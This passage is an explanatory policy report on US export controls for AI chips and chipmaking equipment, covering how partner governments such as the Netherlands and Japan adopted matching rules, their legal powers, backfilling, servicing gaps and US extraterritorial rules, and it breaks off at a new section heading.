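# Allied alignment with US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and what it costs firms in partner economies

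## Chips, chipmaking machines and export controls

Export controls are laws that bar firms from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese and German companies supply machines, memory and manufacturing that no US company could quickly replace, and each answers first to its own government. The United States has therefore pressed those governments to align with it, meaning to adopt controls with the same practical effect as its own. Some have adopted such controls by choice and others under pressure, and in both cases their firms give up sales to Chinese customers.

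### Who makes an AI chip

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design many of the processors that AI developers use, and the software for designing them also comes largely from US firms. Neither company owns a chip factory, or "fab", so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

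The fab builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern. Deposition machines add thin films of material, sometimes one atomic layer at a time, and etching machines remove whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Other tools measure the result, and the cycle repeats dozens of times.

Different countries lead in different steps of chipmaking. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography, far ahead of Japanese firms such as Nikon. The two countries together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The leaders in deposition and etching are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American,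 and Tokyo Electron of Japan. KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Chris McGuire, who worked on US chip controls at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that these five firms (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA) hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023, and only 14 percent of their home market.

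An AI processor is of little use without memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM, and Micron of the United States makes much of the rest. Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and memory on a common base, and TSMC does much of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that a firm can get around limits on newer chips by grouping several older ones in one package.

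Most disputes between Washington and its partners over export controls are about chipmaking machines. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so banning their sale limits what China has today, while banning the sale of machines limits what it can make for years to come. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases its argument for tighter equipment controls on that difference.

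### EUV and immersion DUV

Lithography machines matter most in these arguments, and they are distinguished mainly by the kind of light they use. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at tiny falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A series of near-perfect mirrors, made by Zeiss in Germany, directs this light to the wafer. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

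Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and use longer wavelengths. In the most capable kind, immersion DUV, 193-nanometre light passes through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML and Nikon make immersion machines.

Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, which fit more transistors on a chip. A fab without EUV can still make finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine, shifting the pattern slightly each time, but this takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. The industry names its generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and Chinese fabs have reached 7 nanometres without EUV. McGuire testified in November 2025 that China still could not make more advanced chips at scale, though it was probably making some AI chips at 7 nanometres.

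Export policy is easier to set for EUV machines than for immersion DUV machines, because nobody needs EUV to make older kinds of chips. The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV exports to China in 2019. Immersion DUV is much harder, because the same machine can print a 28-nanometre chip for a car or a 7-nanometre chip for a data centre. Strict controls cost ASML and Nikon ordinary sales, but without them Chinese AI chip production can grow. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse both kinds of machine to China as a rule.

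The partners did not go that far. Chinese buyers took 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. By McGuire's figures, the 2024 purchases made up 70 percent of ASML's worldwide total for that type of machine. McGuire calls this stockpiling, which seems right given how often the rules had tightened. These purchases mean that any later ban will come after many machines have already been delivered, so servicing (repairs, spare parts and software updates) has become nearly as contentious as sales.

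### The security rationale

US officials defend the controls on national security grounds. The Biden administration argued in October 2022 that advanced chips could help China build weapons, violate human rights and run its military logistics faster and more accurately (Fortune, 2023). The published rules relied on a narrower argument that linked chip technology to China's nuclear and missile programmes. According to CSIS, this link was important because many export control powers, in the United States and elsewhere, apply only to weapons of mass destruction. The military uses McGuire lists include autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems.

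Most AI chips go into commercial data centres. US officials justify restricting these sales by citing "military-civil fusion", the US term for Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military ends. If those policies work as US agencies describe, a sale to a civilian buyer in China offers little assurance about who will end up using the chip.

US officials have also openly stated a second aim, staying ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that keeping a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must hold "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The two aims call for much the same controls, but the second is less persuasive abroad. A Dutch or Japanese minister may well accept the argument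 about weapons and still wonder why their country's companies should bear the cost of an American lead.

### Licences and the kinds of control

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. An exporter first checks whether the item, destination, buyer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, it applies to BIS, which weighs all four before deciding. The law sets a 30-day timeline for processing. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, conceded at a hearing in June 2025 that reviews had probably slowed because he had ordered closer scrutiny. Partner countries run their own systems, so ASML applies to the Dutch government and Tokyo Electron to the Japanese one.

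Four kinds of export control matter here. The examples come from the Congressional Research Service and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025).

| Kind of control | What triggers the licence requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | The item | In 2023 Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. |
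| End-user | The recipient | Huawei is on the US Entity List, so its suppliers need a licence. |
| End-use | The purpose | Since October 2022 even an ordinary US machine needs a licence if a Chinese fab will use it to make advanced chips. |
| Countrywide | The destination | Since December 2024 HBM needs a US licence for any buyer in China. |

The kinds of control overlap, since a countrywide control is usually a list-based control that applies to every buyer in a country. US rules also cover services. Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and US toolmakers stopped maintaining machines at the affected fabs after October 2022.

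Under the October 2022 rules, the 14-nanometre plants of SMIC, China's largest foundry, could expect to be refused any American machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could go on buying general-purpose machines but not advanced ones. Setting controls plant by plant spares the trade in older chips, but it works only if officials know what each plant makes and nothing moves between buildings. McGuire doubts both, and describes unlisted Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from listed ones. McGuire proposes countrywide controls on every tool that can make advanced chips. These would be far simpler to enforce, but they would also cover many factories that make only older chips, and therefore a much larger part of what partner firms sell in China.

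A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although Huawei was on the Entity List throughout and SMIC joined it in December 2020. How much trade continues depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. CSIS treats this as an effective ban, although BIS stated in October 2023 that it still leaves room for approval in individual cases. Case-by-case review is milder, and the United States chose it in 2022 for fabs in China owned by companies from trusted countries, which mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK Hynix. Policy can also change without a change in the law. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip it had restricted only months before, on terms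 that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

### Backfilling

Export controls can lead to backfilling, in which firms in one country make the sales that another country forbids its own firms to make. If the United States forbids Lam Research to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab, for example, the fab may buy one from Tokyo Electron instead. Lam then loses the sale, the fab loses little, and the control mainly moves money from California to Tokyo. The US government worried about this from the start. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the US rules would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

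Some chipmaking machines have no ready substitute. CSIS estimated that Dutch and Japanese firms would have had to spend billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, to match the products that US companies dominate, and before 2022 the likely return was too small to justify the investment. A Chinese market without American competitors could have made it worthwhile. CSIS thought China might have recovered in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help, but would probably have needed decades alone. The Dutch and Japanese firms could then have used their profits from China to challenge US firms elsewhere.

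The figures since then suggest some backfilling. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off limits to US firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their revenue from China as a whole grew by 50 percent. The combined figure overstates the backfilling. ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes, so most of its extra sales cannot have replaced American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, so its extra sales are more likely to have replaced theirs.

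Washington also needs partners because controls on US exports alone would not stop ASML's Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory chips from reaching China, even if no foreign firm replaced the lost US sales. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the countries that make memory and equipment. According to CNAS, restrictions work only if everyone acts together, but none of these countries wants to be the first to leave such a large market.

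Kessler raised the issue publicly on 12 June 2025, at a House subcommittee hearing on the BIS budget, warning that other countries must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling" and that the United States might act alone if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not align with its controls. Van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, noted that Kessler did not specify which controls the allies had failed to match, and suggested that servicing was one possibility, since the Dutch government reportedly still allowed it. According to the hearing summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), Kessler called willing alignment the best outcome and named the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with its technology, as the fallback. When a congressman asked about sanctions or tariffs on allies that kept supplying chips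 to China, Kessler answered that all options deserved consideration.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, at first alone.
- January 2023: the Netherlands and Japan reach an understanding with Washington on equipment controls.
- October 2023: BIS extends its controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits.
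- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and applies the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for aligned countries.
- September 2025: BIS withdraws, with effect from the end of the year, the standing permission for US equipment to go to Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.
- April 2026: members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would set partner governments a deadline for alignment.
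- November 2026: a BIS rule on data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies takes effect, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).
- December 2026: a senior House Republican releases a defence bill that includes a softened MATCH Act and still awaits a vote, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

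## How partner governments write matching controls into their own law

Except where the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, it can keep a Dutch or Japanese machine out of China only if the Dutch or Japanese government writes its own rule. US officials ask for one, sometimes sharing intelligence to support the request, and negotiators agree on which machines it should cover. The partner government then looks for an existing law that lets ministers act, since a new law would need a vote in parliament. Ministers add the machines to the national control list, describing them by technical measurements rather than by brand. The partner's own officials then decide on each licence application and enforce the rule.

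The Netherlands had already acted on one such request before 2022. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study (Allen and Goldston, 2025). In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons, and recorded an "emphatic appeal" from the United States over EUV. Acting on the request was legally simple because the Netherlands already required an export licence for EUV machines under an international agreement, and ministers only had to stop granting it. The agreement did not cover immersion DUV machines.

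### The limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide together which weapons and dual-use goods (commercial goods with military uses) should need an export licence. Each member then rules on its own licences. Members can add an item only by consensus, usually once a year, and Allen and Goldston say this can take up to three years even when nobody objects. Russia is a member and has made clear that it will veto changes to the list. The founding document also forbids measures directed "against any state or group of states", which makes Wassenaar poorly suited to controls aimed at China.

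In 2023 the Wassenaar list required a licence for a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" was 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they escape the first test. The second test uses a formula:

feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a fixed allowance for the printing process, which Wassenaar sets at 0.35. The best immersion lenses have an aperture of 1.35. The result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so these machines fall outside the second test too. The formula leaves out repeated exposures, which Chinese fabs use to print much finer features. Any Dutch or Japanese control on immersion machines therefore had to be based on national powers.

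### The January 2023 understanding

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on export controls for chipmaking equipment but published nothing. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained open. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* attributes the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation. Some of the terms may never be published, because governments can carry them out without new regulations. For example, Dutch officials could change their internal policy and refuse export licence applications that they once judged case by case.

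People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from supplying substitutes for the American equipment that China could no longer buy. CSIS inferred the other terms from what Dutch and Japanese firms made, what the US rules of October 2022 showed about Washington's aims, and what Dutch ministers could do without asking parliament.

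CSIS concluded that the three governments had drawn their new line on lithography at immersion DUV machines. Controls on EUV machines were already settled, and the oldest machines were no use for advanced chips, so CSIS reasoned that the new line had to fall somewhere among the DUV machines. A Chinese company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was marketing dry DUV machines, which don't use a film of water, although its best were still prototypes. Immersion machines were a stronger chokepoint, and the US commission on AI had already recommended refusing them to China. CSIS thought the new controls probably covered related components too, but was less sure about consulting services.

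The Dutch and Japanese announcements of March 2023 largely bore this out, as neither government named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, the argument used in the US rules. The Dutch instead chose Article 9, which allows national controls for "reasons of public security" and requires the government to notify the European Commission. ASML had expected that parliament would need to pass new laws, but a ministerial regulation was enough.

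Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, gave parliament three aims for the export controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependencies, and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that these aims go beyond the usual purposes of Wassenaar controls. The third resembles the US goal of staying ahead of China, but it concerns the Netherlands' own technological lead.

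Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, nine and eleven months after the American ones. Chinese companies used the delay to buy equipment. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, which Allen and Goldston cite, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

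### What the Netherlands and Japan have controlled since 2023

| In force | Government | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and mask inspection |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | The most precise immersion DUV machines; three kinds of deposition machine; protective films for EUV masks and the equipment to make them |
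| September 2024 | Japan | Scanning electron microscopes; technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Somewhat less precise immersion DUV machines |
| Announced January 2025 | Japan | 21 items, including chipmaking equipment not controlled before |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Inspection and measuring machines; more deposition and cleaning machines; upgrades that speed up controlled lithography machines; software for optimising DUV masks |
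| 15 November 2025 | Netherlands | Almost nothing new; the most precise immersion machines and several other items move to the EU list |

The first Dutch regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), uses the Wassenaar formula but lowers the constant K from 0.35 to 0.25. This change let the Dutch government control immersion machines without also controlling dry DUV machines. With the lower K, the formula gives 35.7 nanometres for an immersion machine, which is below the 45-nanometre limit, and 52 nanometres for a dry DUV machine, whose lens reaches an aperture of about 0.93.

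The regulation adds a second measurement, overlay, which is how accurately a machine can line up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Small misalignments between repeated exposures spoil the chip. The 2023 rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. Two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, remained outside Dutch control.

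ASML had to apply to the US government for licences to export the 1970i and 1980i, under a US rule that covered the machines even in the Netherlands. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the Dutch licence requirement to an overlay of 2.40 nanometres, and ASML's *Announcement* (2024) said the company would now apply to the Dutch government for both models. Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said she had acted "for reasons of security". The extension widened Dutch control, but since the machines already needed American permission, its most immediate effect was to return the decision to the Dutch government.

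That extension took effect one day after publication, compared with two months for the 2023 regulation. According to the gazette, the quick start was meant to spare the industry significant disadvantages. The short notice also left Chinese buyers no time for a last round of orders.

In April 2025 the Dutch control list grew well beyond lithography. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added, among other things, machines that find wafer defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 percent. The second entry is meant for upgrades to machines that customers may already own. The government said the expansion covered only a small part of the affected companies' products.

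In the latest change, the European Commission amended the EU control list in September 2025, mostly by adding products that the Netherlands already controlled. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed those products from the Dutch lists, with effect from 15 November. Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less now need a licence for export from any EU country, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres remain under Dutch national control. Little changed for ASML, because Dutch customs automatically converted its existing licences. The change matters more for the EU, which adopted a control that began as a national measure outside Wassenaar.

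Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has published a presumption of denial for this equipment. Schreinemacher described Dutch policy in April 2023 as "country-neutral", with officials weighing the product, use, buyer and destination in each case. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japanese officials would not presume denial. Either government can therefore require a licence for the same machine as the United States but reach a different decision on the application.

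### Why Japan's rule names no country

Japan's controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The government tightened this law in 1987, after US intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold milling machines for submarine propellers to the Soviet Union. Article 48 lets ministers require a licence for goods whose export could obstruct "international peace and security". They do not have to identify a threatening country, so Japan could control the 23 types of chipmaking equipment for every destination.

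Japan also had a diplomatic reason for applying its rule to all countries. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, told reporters that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS interprets this as an attempt to reduce the risk of retaliation by not singling out China. The rule is formally broader than the American one because shipments to friendly countries also need a licence. In practice, officials can readily approve those shipments and examine sales to China more closely. German officials told CSIS that their national controls work in much the same way, applying to all countries in theory but effectively exempting EU members and other allies.

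Japan's controls name no country, but they still drew objections from US lawmakers and the Chinese government. China bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, and that October the leaders of the US House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador demanding "urgent action". When Japan announced controls on 21 more items in January 2025, China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to hold back China's chip industry.

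### Legal powers compared

Allen and Goldston compared the powers of five partner economies and the EU in March 2025. The table starts from their findings and adds European changes from November 2025 and a Taiwanese measure from June 2025. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (November 2025) | Common list binding on all members, now including the most precise immersion machines | None; targeting a company takes sanctions, which need unanimity | WMD, military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and certain military uses |
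| Netherlands (November 2025) | EU list plus a national equipment list under Article 9 | None | EU rules | EU rules |
| Germany (national rules as of March 2025) | EU list plus 20 national items, among them wafer inspection and dry etching equipment | None | EU rules | EU rules |
| Japan (March 2025) | International lists plus national additions | List of entities with possible WMD links; 42 added in January 2025 | WMD and certain military uses | WMD |
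| South Korea (March 2025) | International lists; power since August 2024 to join smaller groups, not yet used for chips | Entities under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan (June 2025; otherwise March 2025) | List modelled on the EU's; 12 categories of equipment need a licence for China | National entity list, now including Huawei and SMIC | WMD | None in export control law |

All six partner governments have a way to put chipmaking equipment on a control list. South Korea's power to do so is the newest. Until August 2024, its Foreign Trade Act tied the control list to the traditional international agreements, so Russia could in effect decide what South Korea controlled by using its veto at Wassenaar. The amended act also allows controls under "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could cover an arrangement like the one made in January 2023. As of March 2025, South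 Korea had not used this new power for advanced chip technology. Allen and Goldston link the country's general caution to its export-led economy and fear of Chinese retaliation.

Germany went further in July 2024, when it added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list. Officials told CSIS that they had done so to align with US controls. Earlier, in March 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked Germany to stop Zeiss's optical components from reaching China and that the German government was reluctant. German law lets the government restrict exports to protect "essential security interests", so the reluctance probably had more to do with policy than with legal power.

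The partners are weakest on controls aimed at particular companies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all keep lists of restricted buyers, but in March 2025 Allen and Goldston found that none had publicly listed a Chinese AI or chip company. In June 2025, Taiwan's trade administration added Huawei and SMIC to its Strategic High-Tech Commodities Entity List. Taiwanese exporters now need government approval to send controlled goods to either company.

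A list of restricted companies helps only if a listed company places the order itself. In October 2024 The Wire China reported that TSMC had made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that was passing them to Huawei. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and listing Huawei again would not by itself have exposed Sophgo's order.

### One order for an immersion machine

Suppose a Chinese foundry orders an NXT:1980i for a plant that it says makes 28-nanometre chips. ASML first classifies the machine, which uses 193-nanometre light, has a feature size below 45 nanometres under the Dutch formula, and has an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Those specifications put it on the Dutch national list, so ASML needs a licence. For an NXT:2000i, the requirement would come from the EU list, but Dutch officials would still decide whether to grant the licence.

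ASML sends its application to Dutch customs, naming the exporter, the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer intends to use the machine. The minister for foreign trade can grant the licence and attach conditions, mainly to make sure that the machine reaches the stated plant and stays in its stated use. The minister can withdraw the licence if ASML supplied false information or broke the conditions, or if Dutch foreign and security policy requires it.

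The nearest American comparison is a firm such as Lam Research selling an etching machine to the same plant, since no American company makes a competing lithography machine. Lam has to check the buyer's name against the Entity List, and if the buyer is SMIC, it needs a licence whatever the plant makes. The Netherlands keeps no such list, and its trade minister has told parliament that the Dutch measures apply to products and "not to companies" (Dutch government). Dutch officials can consider who the buyer is, but only because the machine is already on a control list.

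Lam must also find out what the plant produces. If the plant makes logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, BIS will presume denial of a licence, even for a general-purpose machine. ASML could send the same plant an older dry DUV machine without a Dutch licence, unless a weapons-related end-use control or US law applied. ASML would still have to apply for a licence to send the immersion machine, but the Dutch government has published no presumption of denial.

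If a plant makes only 28-nanometre chips and its owner is not on the Entity List, a US supplier can have an advantage over a Dutch one. Under the October 2022 US rules, Lam could ship the plant a general-purpose etching machine without a licence. ASML would still have to apply for a licence to ship its NXT:1980i, because the Dutch requirement covers exports of that machine to any plant outside the EU.

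After delivery, Lam's engineers also need a US licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every part they use is made outside the US, but Dutch law places no equivalent restriction on ASML's engineers.

### Servicing and the other gaps

The partners' controls were narrower than the US controls from the start. In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chipmaking in China, create an equivalent of the Entity List, or impose specific controls on China's production of its own chipmaking equipment.

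Dutch law covers some servicing. The control list includes specially designed components for the listed machines and the software and technology needed to use them. ASML may therefore need a licence to send a replacement part or a software update, and the government can slow maintenance by refusing one. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse. But servicing was reportedly continuing in June 2025, and IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) describes how the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to restrict it further. These reports are consistent if officials have refused licences for some parts and approved others, but the government has not published enough to confirm this.

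Repairs and recalibration by engineers are harder to control. EU law restricts such services only when they contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and the other partners' rules are at least as narrow. The American rule began with a similar limit, but in October 2022 BIS declared that support for advanced chip production in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, which brought ordinary maintenance under an existing power. Allen and Goldston find that the partners do not accept this interpretation.

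The Dutch government could adopt it with little change to its existing reasoning. In a 2023 Staatscourant notice, it justified the equipment controls partly on the ground that chips made with the equipment could help to develop weapons of mass destruction. A court might still find the link between a repair visit and a weapon too remote. Even so, the servicing gap seems to result more from how the government chooses to read the law than from a lack of legal authority.

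Other gaps do come from missing legal powers. EU governments cannot put Huawei on an export control list of companies because EU law provides for no such list. None of the partners has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Because Japan lacked such a rule, Japanese firms could legally avoid its 2019 restrictions on exporting several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. They moved production to their subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and the restrictions lost much of their effect.

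Enforcement capacity is a less convincing explanation in the Dutch case. The government expected its first regulation to produce 24 applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, and the 2024 extension to add nine at first and then five a year. A small office can process that many. Verifying what happens inside a Chinese fab is much harder, and ASML offers little help. In a written reply to the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur*, ASML (2025) said that suppliers cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers belong under export controls and that national security is a matter for governments. The European Commission cannot do this work instead, because it does not process applications or investigate violations.

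Capacity matters more in Taiwan, where the Sophgo case showed how an intermediary could get around a restriction on Huawei. A Taiwanese government-funded institute also found engineers in Taiwan working remotely for Bitmain, a Chinese company designing AI chips. A control on goods could not stop this work because no machine crossed a border.

Dutch policy is the main obstacle to matching US controls on servicing. ASML earns money from servicing machines long after delivering them, and Dutch ministers object to Washington setting the terms. In mid-2026 the cabinet agreed, in answers to parliament, that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls (Dutch government). That November it called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

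## How US law reaches goods made in partner countries

The United States can also regulate a Dutch or Japanese machine without the agreement of that country's government. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, apply to many goods that have never been in the United States. BIS's *Part 734* defines their scope, which includes US-made parts anywhere in the world, foreign machines that contain enough controlled US parts, foreign machines that depend on US technology, and some work that Americans do abroad.

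Many shipments of items under the EAR need no licence, but the exporter still has to check the item, buyer, destination and use. A US licence does not replace a national one, so a company may need approval from two governments for the same machine.

### US-made parts

A part that originates in the United States stays under US law wherever it goes. If a pump made in California needs a licence for China, a Dutch company that stores it in Europe must get a licence from BIS before sending it to a Chinese fab. This gives the United States some control over servicing, since repairs often require spare parts and some of those are American.

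A company can avoid this rule by using a foreign part that does not depend on US technology. It can also build the American part into a foreign machine. US law then applies to the whole machine only if it meets one of the tests described below.

Moving final assembly abroad does not by itself take a product outside US export controls. Applied Materials argued that its ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer, were foreign products because of work done outside the United States. BIS rejected the argument and penalised the company. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS cared about how much of the machine's content came from outside the United States, but did not specify how much would make it a foreign product.

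US law also restricts parts for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. A supplier needs a licence to send them any part on the US control list for use in developing or producing such equipment. In December 2024 BIS made clear that this applies even if another supplier first builds the part into a larger foreign-made component.

### The de minimis rule

A foreign machine with American parts inside can escape US law if those parts make up a small enough share of its value. Lawyers call this allowance "de minimis", from the Latin for something too small to matter. BIS sets out the calculation:

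US share (%) = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the machine × 100

A US part counts as "controlled" if shipping it directly from the United States to the same destination would require a licence. The calculation therefore excludes most ordinary parts, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (2026) by Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese compliance company TIMEWELL. The exporter does the calculation itself, using fair market prices, and must keep a record of its method.

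The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS sets it at zero for certain goods.

A hypothetical European machine worth €60 million contains €6 million of controlled US parts, or 10 percent of its value. US law would not apply to it under the 25 percent threshold, which allows up to €15 million of such parts in a machine at that price. Nor would it apply under a 10 percent threshold, because the rule allows a share equal to the limit. Under a zero threshold, US law would apply even if the machine's only controlled US part were worth €50.

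The manufacturer can lower the share by replacing American parts or by choosing American parts that need no licence for China. If only €3 million of the parts in the example needed a licence, the share would fall to 5 percent. This helps only if no other provision of US law applies to the machine.

BIS sets a zero threshold for US content in certain immersion machines bound for plants that make advanced logic chips, so any US content brings those machines under US export controls. ASML therefore once needed American licences for two of its older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The zero threshold no longer applies once the country from which a machine is first exported puts it on its own control list, as the Netherlands did for both models in September 2024.

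### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule applies to foreign-made products based on whether they depend on US technology and on where they are going or who is buying them. It sets no minimum percentage of US content, so a machine can fall under it without containing any American parts. Most versions of the rule apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, the destination or buyer.

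A product can depend on US technology in two main ways. It may be a direct product of American technology or software that the rule specifies, such as a machine built from American designs. It may also come from a factory whose equipment is itself a direct product of that technology. One important machine is enough, and BIS counts equipment used at any stage of production, including testing. A single American inspection tool can bring all the chips from a Taiwanese production line within the rule. Hamamoto points out that a Japanese tool based on US technology has the same effect.

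The United States made the rule a major tool against China in 2020 by applying it to Huawei. In October 2022 it added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers, and another for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. By October 2026 the regulations contained 11 versions. Some are very broad. The Huawei version applies to any type of product, and Hamamoto cites a $300 million settlement over hard disk drives, which are not specialised AI or chipmaking goods.

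A firm can fall outside the rule by selling to a destination and buyer the rule does not cover, or by making the product without the specified US technology. The second option is almost useless for chips. Allen and Goldston conclude that US machines are so common in fabs that effectively every chip in the world now counts as American under the equipment rules.

US controls also restrict partner countries' exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They apply to HBM that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, as all HBM in production in December 2024 did. The existing rule for advanced chips covers foreign-made HBM if its production depends on the specified US technology. *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the official online edition of US regulations (eCFR), contains no exemption for HBM from partner countries. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore need US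 permission to sell HBM to China from their South Korean factories, and BIS applies a presumption of denial if the buyer is a Chinese company.

### What US persons may support

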